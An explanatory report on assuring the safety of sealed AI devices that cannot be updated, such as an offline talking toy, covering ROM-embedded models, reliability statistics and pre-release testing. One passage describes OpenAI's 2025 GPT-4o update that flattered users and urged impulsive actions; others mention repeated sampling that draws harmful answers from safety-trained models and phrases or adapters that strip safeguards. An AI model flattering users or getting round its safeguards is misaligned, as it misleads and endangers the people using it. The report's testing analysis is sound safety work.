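# Safety assurance for AI devices that cannot be corrected after sale

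## What a sealed AI device is and which means of correction it lacks

A sealed AI device is a consumer product whose AI model and software nobody can change, configure or oversee after its sale. The model runs inside the product, the product has no connection to its maker, and the owner has few controls beyond a power switch. If the model in a sealed talking toy ships with a fault, every unit keeps that fault until its owner returns it, throws it away or wears it out.

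Most AI products can be corrected after release. A cloud chatbot, for example, runs on its maker's servers, where the maker can alter it at any time. Developers have come to rely on releasing a model, watching what happens and repairing what goes wrong. Because a sealed device cannot be repaired this way, its safety depends more on the evidence gathered before release, on what the device does when its model is unreliable, and on whatever the maker can still do about units in people's homes. Few products today are fully sealed, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as internet-connected toys, medical devices with fixed software and recalls of ordinary goods, some of which are much more comparable than others.

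The commentator falkai (2026), in *AI baked into silicon*, likens a model fixed in hardware to an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. In both cases the developer cannot log use, withdraw access or push out a repair. But open weights can be copied, whereas a person who wants a thousand sealed devices has to buy a thousand of them. falkai also expects the cheapest chips, which would spread most widely, to carry the least capable models, which would be more likely to be rude than to help anyone make a pathogen. This prediction is based on model size rather than measurement, and it leaves out the harms that matter most in a toy, such as a wrong answer about a swallowed battery, which even a weak model could give.

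### The missing correction channels

A correction channel is any way to fix or contain a fault after sale. A sealed device lacks five such channels, as well as the usage reports from which its maker would learn when to use them.

A software update replaces the model, or the code around it, in units that people already own. It can repair faults that new instructions would not fix, such as a model that keeps giving wrong first-aid advice. A server-side change is quicker. When the model runs on the maker's computers, the maker can rewrite its standing instructions, block a topic or swap in another model without touching the product. This suits problems that spread fast, such as a wording that users have found to get past the filters. Remote shutdown is for serious faults that cannot yet be repaired.

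User settings let a household change behavior that doesn't suit it, even if the maker would never regard that behavior as a defect. A parent may want to rule out ghost stories, for example. Human reviewers read some of the conversations and catch fluent but wrong answers that an automatic filter lets through. Usage reports let the maker learn of faults too rare or too odd to have turned up in testing, though the reports don't correct those faults by themselves.

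The table compares the usual arrangement in four kinds of product. Individual makers differ, most of all in the phone column.

| Channel | Cloud chatbot | Connected AI toy | Phone's on-device model | Sealed device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Yes | Yes for the model on the server; varies for software in the toy | Yes, with system or app updates | None |
| Server-side change | Yes | Yes | Little, while the model runs locally | None |
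| Remote shutdown | Yes | Yes, for the AI functions | Sometimes, through an update | None |
| User settings | Yes | Usually, in a parent's app | Yes | None beyond the power switch |
| Human review | Possible | Possible | Not by default | None |
| Usage reports to the maker | Yes | Yes | Limited, often only with consent | None |

A connected toy works much more like a chatbot than its appearance suggests. Curio, which makes talking plush toys, explains that the toy sends a child's speech over wifi to the company's servers, where a language model generates the reply, and that without wifi the product would be an ordinary plush. Relying on the servers reduces the child's privacy, but it also lets the maker correct or stop the toy after sale. The failures that testers have found in connected toys occurred even though the makers had this ability.

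An AI model that runs locally on a phone is not necessarily sealed, because the phone's operating system still receives updates. FH St. Pölten, an Austrian university of applied sciences, describes local processing as involving no outgoing data traffic. Its example is Magic Cue, an Android 16 feature that suggests actions based on what the user is doing. Advertising tends to mention that a model runs offline but not whether it is sealed.

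Sealed is also different from *locked*. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input and does not change in use, but its maker may still replace it with a new version. A language model usually picks each word with some randomness, so a sealed toy that uses one could give two different answers to the same question. That toy would not be locked, and a tester might see a good answer and miss a bad one.

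### Why a device ends up sealed

Some makers prefer to seal their devices. A product with no connection needs no servers and sends no recordings of children anywhere. The lack of updates can also be a selling point. Coward, in *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids*, recommends a home-build kit called OpenToys partly because its model will not change without the owner's knowledge. Makers also have a commercial motive, since, as falkai points out, a gadget whose model cannot improve gives its owner a reason to buy next year's.

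In other products, the hardware is too limited for updates. To update a model in the field, a device needs a way to receive the new file (a radio or a port), software that checks that the file comes from the maker, and usually enough memory to hold the old and new versions side by side, so that it still works if the battery dies during the update. A model with one billion four-bit weights takes up half a gigabyte, so holding two versions takes a full gigabyte. The designer of a cheap toy may well leave all this out. Low cost alone does not rule out updates, though. The small controller inside an OpenToys toy accepts new firmware from the owner's Mac, but it has no room for the language model, which runs on the Mac.

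The third cause is a chip with the model's weights built into it. A maker can reverse a preference at the design stage and can remedy limited hardware by spending more per unit, but changing weights built into silicon requires making another chip. Legal duties to provide updates are therefore much easier to apply to the first two causes than to the third.

### Models in read-only memory

A chip is printed in layers, and a photomask, a stencil for light, sets the pattern of each layer. In mask ROM (read-only memory), the stored data is part of that pattern, so it cannot be rewritten after manufacture. The memory is a grid of address lines and output lines with a transistor at each crossing. A crossing reads as 1 if its transistor connects the two lines and as 0 if it does not.

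ROM is attractive because it is dense. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a bit of ROM needs one transistor, while a bit of SRAM, the rewritable memory normally found on processors, needs six. In one current manufacturing process, a ROM cell takes up about a third of the area of an SRAM cell. At that density, a whole language model can fit next to the circuits that do its arithmetic. An ordinary processor has to fetch the weights from separate memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and this takes most of the time and energy.

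Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled a chip of this kind, the HC1, in February 2026. It holds Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta with eight billion weights. In the launch post, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, chief executive Bajic gives the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for each user, on Taalas's own measurements. To fit the model in, Taalas quantised it heavily, storing the weights with fewer bits, a mixture of three and six. Bajic concedes some loss of quality compared with the same model on graphics processors. Quantisation can also affect safety behaviour.

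A chip with a different model needs new masks. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, Taalas changes two of the chip's metal layers and can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. This allows a quick update to the next batch of chips but doesn't help people who own existing ones.

Yet the HC1 is not fully sealed, because it has SRAM as well as ROM. The SRAM holds the working memory of a conversation and can also hold adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a frozen model. If *W* is a fixed matrix of weights and *x* is its input, the chip with an adapter computes *Wx* + *ABx* instead of *Wx*, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices that the operator can change. If *W* is square with 4,096 rows and the adapter has rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), *A* and *B* together hold about 131,000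 numbers, less than 1% of the nearly 17 million in *W*. By changing *A* and *B*, an operator can shift the model's tone or suit it to a task, and might be able to suppress a known fault. But falkai notes that an attacker with physical access could use the same memory to remove safeguards.

SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the device must reload the adapter from other storage at every start. A product built on such a chip is sealed if that storage is read-only, because the adapter is then as fixed as everything else. If the maker can write to the storage after sale, a correction channel exists.

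The HC1 is, in any case, very different from a toy. The Next Platform puts its consumption at about 200 watts a card, and Taalas launched it as an online service, where the company can filter inputs and outputs and switch the service off. AMD also plans to use the technology in data centres. AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had reached a definitive agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and would combine the technology with its Instinct processors. AMD announced completion on 17 November, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report, and DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* also describes the purchase as complete. The price is less certain. The Russian news item *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) gives up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional, while *AMD-Aktie* reports that AMD has named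 no figure.

Researchers have proposed designs closer to consumer hardware. ROMA, by Wang and colleagues, stores a Llama model of three or eight billion weights in ROM and its adapters in SRAM. They synthesised the circuit in software and estimated that it would draw 33 watts and have a chip area of 504 square millimetres. BitROM (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only the weight values −1, 0 and +1, which allows two weights to share a transistor. Adapters about 0.3% of the model's size were enough to adjust it to new tasks.

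*TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three values and turns the weights into logic circuits in which zeros take up no space. Its estimated power draw is 5.3 watts for a model of two billion weights, the closest of these figures to what a portable product could supply. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) goes furthest and makes each weight a piece of wiring, so changing the model requires a new chip. An ordinary processor beside the chip still handles attention (the step that relates each word to the earlier ones) and chooses the next word. From simulation and small tests on reprogrammable hardware, Li projects a cost of $89 a chip for a model of 1.1 billion weights at a volume of 100,000.

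Wang and colleagues defend the fixed base model by arguing that such models have matured and will need replacing only every few years. Li reasons similarly, listing medical diagnosis among the suitable uses because such systems change every year or two. This reasoning addresses the concern about missing out on improvements but not the concern about faults, because a dangerous answer can come to light in the first week. Guan and colleagues, however, list correcting errors in the base model as one purpose of their adapter layer, which amounts to an argument for leaving a correction channel open.

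### Offline products on sale in 2026

A brief web search for consumer products that run a language model entirely offline found five candidates. None was a toy, and none was clearly sealed.

Three of the five are general computers or run on one. Survival Expert's survival assistant, which starts at $2,499, is a Mac Mini with a screen and a keyboard in a rugged case. Docket Survival is a USB drive with ten models, some advertised as "uncensored", for use with the buyer's own machine. The Pocket Lab from Tiiny AI, shown at the CES trade fair in 2026, is a small computer that runs models of up to 120 billion weights. The owner of any of these can presumably install a different model, so they lack little besides the maker's oversight.

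The other two come closer. Last Beacon is a pocket device that gives spoken survival advice without any connection, but it is in early access and the vendor takes no money until it ships. AI-In-A-Box, by the American company Useful Sensors, answers spoken questions using a model on a low-cost processor. It launched before 2026, at a price TechPowerUp reported as $299. Both work offline, but either might still accept new software through a cable.

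No sealed product with a language model has been confirmed, but the search was too short to show that none exists. The parts for one are available. Sensory's *AI That Listens, Sees, and Understands* advertises on-device speech recognition that is tuned to children's voices and passes its text to a language model, which may also be on the device.

### An invented toy, and some terms from safety engineering

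There is no confirmed product to study, so this report uses an invented one as its running example. It is an offline talking toy with a microphone, a speaker, a small language model and a power switch. It has no radio, data port or settings, and it keeps no record of what anyone says to it. The maker sells 100,000 units, and each lasts two years. Each child has 40 exchanges a day with the toy, where an exchange is one thing the child says and the toy's reply.

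All the units of a product in use make up its fleet, and the fleet's total use over its life is its exposure. Here the exposure is

100,000 units × 40 exchanges × 730 days = 2.92 billion exchanges,

or 29,200 for each toy. The figure is generous, because it assumes that no child loses interest and no toy ends up under a bed. If real use came to a quarter of that, the exposure would still be 730 million. The quantity to set against it is the failure rate, the probability of a harmful output per exchange. Every unit carries the same model, so a question that draws a harmful reply from one toy is likely to draw it from others, and nothing the maker learns from the first case will change the rest.

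In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a reply telling a child that a poisonous berry is good to eat. *Verification* checks whether the product meets its written specification. If the specification requires a toy to refuse every question on a list about medicines, testers ask the questions and count the refusals. *Validation* checks whether meeting the specification makes the product fit for its actual use. The toy could refuse every question on the list and still fail validation, because a five-year-old asks about "the sweets in the bathroom" and the list only uses the word "pills".

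A *fallback* is the simpler behaviour that a device switches to when it cannot rely on its main model. In the toy, the fallback might be a dozen recorded phrases. A guard model, which is a second and usually smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs, might trigger the switch. A *safe state* is a condition that the device can hold indefinitely without causing harm. Silence would probably be a safe state for a toy, but not for a hearing aid, because the wearer may be crossing a road when the sound stops.

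A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker of a connected product can revise the argument as reports come in and update the products already sold to match. The maker of a sealed toy can also revise the argument, but can change only later batches, not the toys already sold.

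## Calculations: the cost of uncorrected faults and the limits of testing

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) calculated how much safer aircraft software becomes when engineers can repair it after release. The same calculation applies to the talking toy.

By the estimates Bishop cites, testing can show at best that software fails less than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If each critical system in an airliner failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, then with 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40. The software must therefore be much safer in service than its tests could show, and Bishop wanted an argument for this that a regulator could accept before the aircraft flew. He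 relied on two facts that testing leaves out, that pilots and backup systems stop most software failures from becoming accidents and that engineers who find a fault can remove it from every aircraft.

### How repair limits the number of failures

Suppose that a program has one dangerous fault. Each time the fault causes a failure, engineers succeed in removing it with probability *p*, which is the chance that they diagnose it multiplied by the chance that their repair works. Call the expected number of failures *m*. One failure has to happen before anyone can act. After that, with probability 1 − *p*, the fault is still there and another *m* failures lie ahead on average. So

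*m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*.

If *p* is 0.1, the fault causes ten failures on average before it is gone. *N* faults cause at most *N*/*p* failures on average. If each failure leads to an accident with probability *a*, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is at most *Na*/*p*.

Neither the failure rate nor the size of the fleet appears in this result. Engineers meet a frequent fault early and a rare one late, but each causes about the same number of failures first. Without repair there is no such ceiling:

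failures = failure rate × exposure.

If the fleet doubles in size, or stays in use for twice as long, the number of failures doubles too.

People go on using the product while engineers work on the repair. To allow for this, Bishop calculates when the fleet would reach *N*/*p* failures, adds the repair time, and counts every failure up to that later date. His example is an aircraft electronics unit with one dangerous fault, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a *p* of 0.1 and an *a* of 0.001. The maker sells ten units a month, and each is in use 60% of the time. The fleet reaches ten failures after about 6.8 months. A three-month repair time extends the count to 9.8 months, when the growing fleet has had 21 failures, equivalent to 0.021 accidents.

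Bishop estimates that the accident rate, averaged over five years of sales, is no more than 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to aviation's target of 10⁻⁹. Without repair, the rate would be 10⁻⁷. He appears to have made a mistake in the last step, where he divides by 16 million operating hours although his own formula for fleet growth gives about 7.9 million. The corrected rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, so repair still cuts accidents by a factor of about 40, rather than 80.

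When Bishop raised the failure rate a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per hour, accidents also rose a hundredfold without repair, but only about fourfold with it. Once an updatable product has reached a moderate standard, further improvement before release therefore makes little difference to its lifetime accident total, whereas in a sealed product every tenfold cut in the failure rate before release reduces harm tenfold.

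To apply the model to the toy, assume that all 100,000 units go into use on the same day and together handle 4 million exchanges a day. If a single fault produces one harmful reply per million exchanges, the toys give four harmful replies a day. The table compares the sealed toy with a connected version whose maker needs 30 days to repair the fault.

| Chance that a harmful reply leads to a repair | Harmful replies over two years |
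|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 130 |
| 1 in 100 | 220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,120 |
| None (sealed toy) | 2,920 |

In the first row, ten harmful replies occur before one prompts a repair, and another 120 occur during the 30 days.

Bishop uses a *p* of 0.1, assuming that investigators can reconstruct a failure from flight recordings. A toy's harmful reply is heard by a child, who may not know that anything is wrong. A parent has to overhear it, recognise the problem and write to the maker, so one in 1,000 seems more realistic than one in ten. If fewer than about one in 2,800 harmful replies leads to a repair, the connected toy does no better than the sealed one. An update channel is therefore worth much less if the maker has no usage reports or human review for finding what to repair. A recall can replace a repair, but only for units whose owners respond.

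### Whether a language model has countable faults

The model takes the number of faults, *N*, as an input, which is reasonable for ordinary software. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes software failures as deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same failure. Reliability then depends on how often real use involves inputs from a defective region. Engineers can correct the code responsible for that region without changing most of the program.

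A language model's behaviour comes from all its weights together, not from a separate piece of code for each answer, so retraining it to avoid one harmful answer can change others. Because its output is partly random, a question may get a harmful reply only once in fifty tries. It is also unclear what counts as one fault. If the toy tells a child that the sweets in the bathroom are fine to eat, the fault might be that one sentence, every rewording of it, bad advice about medicines in general, or a tendency to agree with whatever the child suggests. Depending on which definition is used, *N* could be one or 10,000 for the same model.

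The value of repair depends greatly on this choice. If the overall rate stays at one harmful reply per million exchanges but is divided equally among 10,000 separate faults, each fault appears once in ten billion exchanges, and most will never appear during the fleet's life. Even if the maker permanently removed each fault as soon as it first appeared, the toys would still give about 2,530 harmful replies, against 2,920 with no repair. A connected toy would then have hardly any advantage over a sealed one.

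Conventional software also has rare faults of this kind. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these rare faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

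Nobody can know in advance how much of a language model's harm will come from rare faults. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines the probability that a system will fail unsafely in a way testers have not yet seen. That probability falls towards zero as testing continues. But without assumptions about how the failures are distributed, testers cannot predict how fast it will fall, because a long enough tail of rare failures could keep it near 1. In the paper's method, testers recalculate an upper limit on this probability as results come in, and stop once the limit drops below a threshold they have chosen.

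However, one repair to a language model can cover many wordings, which favours the connected toy. A maker who hears about the sweets in the bathroom can block all conversation about medicines. *N* then counts subjects or tendencies instead of sentences, and it may be small enough for Bishop's ceiling to be useful. The ceiling is probably a fair guide for faults that appear under many wordings, but a poor one for isolated oddities. Bishop acknowledged in 2013 that standards and certification bodies did not accept this type of argument even for aircraft, and that early users could face a higher risk until the repairs arrived.

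### What a clean test run establishes

Without repair, the maker has to show before release that the failure rate is low. Suppose that testers run *n* exchanges and find no harmful reply. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The standard rule at 95% confidence is to rule out any *q* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest *q* that remains satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *q*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q*, so

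*q* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*. Engineers have used it for the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer's final version went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence.

If the toy passes 300,000 test exchanges without a harmful reply, its failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. By ordinary engineering standards, this is a demanding test. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, which asks for the same number of clean demands at the highest of its four safety levels. But the fleet gets through 300,000 exchanges in less than two hours. Over its life,

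10⁻⁵ × 2.92 billion = about 29,000 harmful replies

remain possible, or one for every three or four toys. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

To bring the bound on the expected number of harmful replies down to one, the maker needs 3/*n* × 2.92 billion to be no more than 1, which takes about 8.8 billion clean tests. For any product, getting this assurance from testing alone takes three times as many tests as the fleet will ever have exchanges. An expected number of one would still leave a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply.

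According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), an observer who starts with no opinion about a product and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failure should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. The product therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. With exchanges as the measure of time, the toy fleet's chance of a life with no harmful reply is about 1 in 10,000 after 300,000 clean tests and 75% after 8.8 billion.

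An observer who already has good grounds for trusting the product can be more optimistic, but nearly all of that optimism then comes from those grounds rather than from the testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 1,000 hours of testing support a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer already more or less believed that figure. A maker's good record doesn't add much. By their formula, if all five of a maker's earlier products met the required standard, the next one has a six in seven chance of meeting it.

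Not every harmful reply injures a child, and this reduces the number of tests needed. If one harmful reply in 1,000 led to an injury, 8.8 million clean tests would be enough to bound expected injuries at one. But that fraction is a guess, and a maker could easily choose one that reduces the testing required. The definition of a failure also affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies failure probability by the number of queries, uses three definitions: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus missing refusals, and both plus gibberish. A toy maker should settle on a definition before testing starts, since it could otherwise be tempted to reclassify the one bad reply that spoils a clean run.

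### What aviation found, and how a toy differs

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a NASA-style requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement would fail, on average, once in about ten billion hours of testing. That would take over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

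Engineers can remove bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but progress slows because frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. When Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure that the system had reached, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

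Redundancy adds less reliability than multiplying failure rates suggests, because programs written by separate teams do not fail independently. If they did, and three programs that each failed once in a million runs voted on every output, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. A toy maker could wrongly assume independence when adding a guard model. If the main model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 exchanges and the guard misses one harmful reply in 1,000, the combined rate is one in 100 million only if the guard's misses are unrelated to the main model's errors, and a child's odd phrasing may well confuse both models.

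In one respect, though, the toy is a much easier case than an aircraft. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it for a billion hours of flight takes about a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, could meet the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing. A toy has only 40 exchanges a day, and a computer can generate replies much faster than a child can ask for them. At the 17,000 tokens per second that Taalas claims for its chip, and 100 tokens per reply, 100 such chips could produce 8.8 billion replies in six days. (A toy would use a different chip, which could itself change some of the replies.)

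But somebody has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and Butler and Finelli warn that judging the output can take longer than producing it. At ten seconds a reply, human readers would need about 24 million hours, or some 13,500 working years, so the maker would have to use another model as the judge.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument, but observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now came from the test equipment and the means of judging results. At Sizewell B the judging was fairly easy, because the correct response to every simulated emergency was to shut the reactor down. There is no equally simple rule for what a toy should say. If a judge misses a tenth of harmful replies at random, the maker can compensate by running about 11% more tests. But if it always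 accepts one kind of harmful reply, such as confident but wrong first-aid advice, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being cited for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. They had never set one and thought it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. For a talking toy, the practical limit is probably the point where the judge's mistakes become more common than the harmful replies it is meant to find.

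### Why tests must resemble real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test exchanges come from the same distribution as children's exchanges with the toy. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability independent of its users, because two people can use the same model and see very different failure rates.

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is about something in the bathroom cabinet, and the toy answers a tenth of these harmfully. Its failure rate is then 10⁻⁵, or 29,200 harmful replies over the fleet's life. A sample of 300,000 real exchanges would include about 30 on this subject, with about three harmful replies. If adults wrote the 300,000 test exchanges and none of them thought of the bathroom cabinet, the test could find no harmful replies.

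Testers who know the operational profile can run fewer tests by testing a dangerous subject more often than it occurs in real use and then correcting for the difference. In the example, 30,000 clean tests about the bathroom cabinet would put the failure rate on that subject below 10⁻⁴. The subject accounts for one exchange in 10,000, so it would contribute less than 10⁻⁸ to the overall rate, or at most about 29 harmful replies over the fleet's life. Researchers have also developed ways to forecast rare outputs from small samples, which would reduce the number of tests further.

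The figure of once in 10,000 exchanges is hard to establish for a sealed toy. The maker of a connected toy can count how often the subject comes up, but a sealed toy sends back no data, so its maker has to take the figure from an earlier connected product or from recorded play sessions and hope that children will treat the new toy the same way. Makers also can't plan extra tests for subjects that nobody thought of.

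Exchanges in the same conversation also affect each other, and Zhao points out that 2,000 dependent observations can provide as little information as a far smaller number of independent ones. If the 300,000 test exchanges came from 10,000 conversations of 30 exchanges each, and each conversation went right or wrong as a whole, the testers would have only 10,000 independent results. They then could not rule out as many as about 29,000 bad conversations over the fleet's life, each of which might contain several harmful replies.

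Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the calculation's assumption that software has the same probability of failure every time it runs. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail the next time. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for almost four years without a fault. Running a million copies for an hour each does not show what one copy will do over months. Similarly, thousands of short test conversations with the toy may be little help in predicting how it will respond in the fortieth exchange of a long afternoon, when the model is working from everything said earlier. Switching the toy off between conversations would limit the problem if that clears its memory, and Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant probability may be reasonable for software that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

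They would rather use mathematical proof that software meets its requirements, and they cite aviation's record as evidence for good development practice. They say no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the industry's standard failed to implement its requirements, though several accidents happened when the software correctly carried out unsafe requirements. Proof needs an exact statement of what the software must do, and nobody has one for "says nothing harmful to a five-year-old". Proof may work for the simpler parts of a sealed toy, but the maker has to rely mainly on testing for the language model, despite testing's weaknesses.

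### The case for sealing

Sealing makes the test evidence last longer. Daniels and Tudor note that a statistical claim about software holds only for the version tested, on the hardware used in the test, so a new version requires new tests. A connected toy with monthly updates would have 24 versions in two years. If its maker could run 7.2 million test exchanges across all of them, each version would get 300,000. The maker of a sealed toy could run all 7.2 million on a single version, which would lower the bound on harmful replies from about 29,000 to about 1,200. The real advantage is smaller, because tests of one version are some guide to the next. The evidence for a sealed toy also ages somewhat, because the model stays the same while children pick up new words and crazes and new products appear in the bathroom cabinet.

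A sealed device is also safe from bad updates. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They add that in some large programs with a long history of fixes, a further fix was as likely to make the program worse as better. Bishop's model leaves out this risk because it assumes that repairs introduce no new faults.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the company's standard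 tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People who had been using an acceptable model got a worse one without asking for it, which could not have happened with a sealed device. But the same model would presumably have passed the same tests for use in a sealed device, where the fault would have lasted for years instead of about five days.

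A rough calculation compares a connected toy, whose model is updated every month, with a sealed toy, whose model never changes. Assume that every version, including the first, is equally likely to have a serious fault that testing misses. If a faulty version always stays in place until the next arrives, both toys have the same expected time with a fault. If the maker withdraws a faulty version after five days, the connected toy's expected time is about a sixth as long. Sealing would then be safer only if updates were more than about six times as likely to be faulty as the original release. That could happen if the maker tested the first version thoroughly and rushed the rest.

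Security is the remaining argument for sealing. An update channel gives access to every unit at once, so anyone who stole the maker's key for signing updates could install a different model in 100,000 toys overnight. An attacker who wants to alter sealed toys has to get hold of them one at a time. But some attacks need only words, and if schoolchildren discover a phrase that makes a sealed toy ignore its safeguards, that phrase will keep working for the rest of the toy's life.

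## Experiments that estimate rare harmful outputs before release

The 3/*n* rule treats each test exchange as one trial with one outcome. But a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer a question safely thousands of times and then answer it harmfully. Suppose one wording of the bathroom-cabinet question makes up one exchange in 10,000 and draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. Over the fleet's life, children will ask it 292,000 times and get about 29 harmful replies. A tester who asks it once will almost certainly get a safe answer and mark the question as safe.

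### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much risk a single answer can fail to reveal. They gave five openly available, safety-trained models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of requests that a safe model should refuse, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain someone's bank details. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safeguards.

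Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
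| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking more samples also changed which model appeared safer. With fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more samples it gave harmful answers to more requests. A device maker that compared the models using only a few answers per request could choose the worse one for a large fleet.

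The last column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even with a model that never gave any. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge's error rate is lower. Even if every answer it flagged from that model was harmless, the rate would be only about one in 50,000, which would explain a figure of 18% but not 74%. Unless the judge makes more mistakes with the other models' refusals, most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models is real.

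Few children will ask a toy for help with bank fraud, so these percentages don't directly predict how often a toy would give harmful answers. The smallest model, with one billion weights, is the closest in size to what a cheap toy could run, and it did worst by a wide margin. But five models are too few to separate the effects of size and training. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B are about the same size, yet Qwen gave harmful answers to more than three times as many requests.

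### Estimating the risk of a single question

The probability that a particular question draws a harmful answer is its per-query risk. Measuring it by asking 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They took answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more readily, and then corrected for the modification. With *k* answers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ from the copy, the estimate for the original model is

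risk ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the original would write answer *x*ᵢ, *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the copy would write it, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every token.

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful one. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimated risk is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

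The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every answer that the original can. But if the copy rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often, most runs will miss that kind and their estimates will be too low. In the experiments, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. The method needs the model's weights, which a toy's maker has but an outside tester who buys the toy in a shop does not.

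The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), two faults that innocent questions can bring out, although the researchers tried only 20 leading questions for each. Such questions are closer to what a toy would be asked. For example, a child might say that the tablets are sweets and want the toy to agree.

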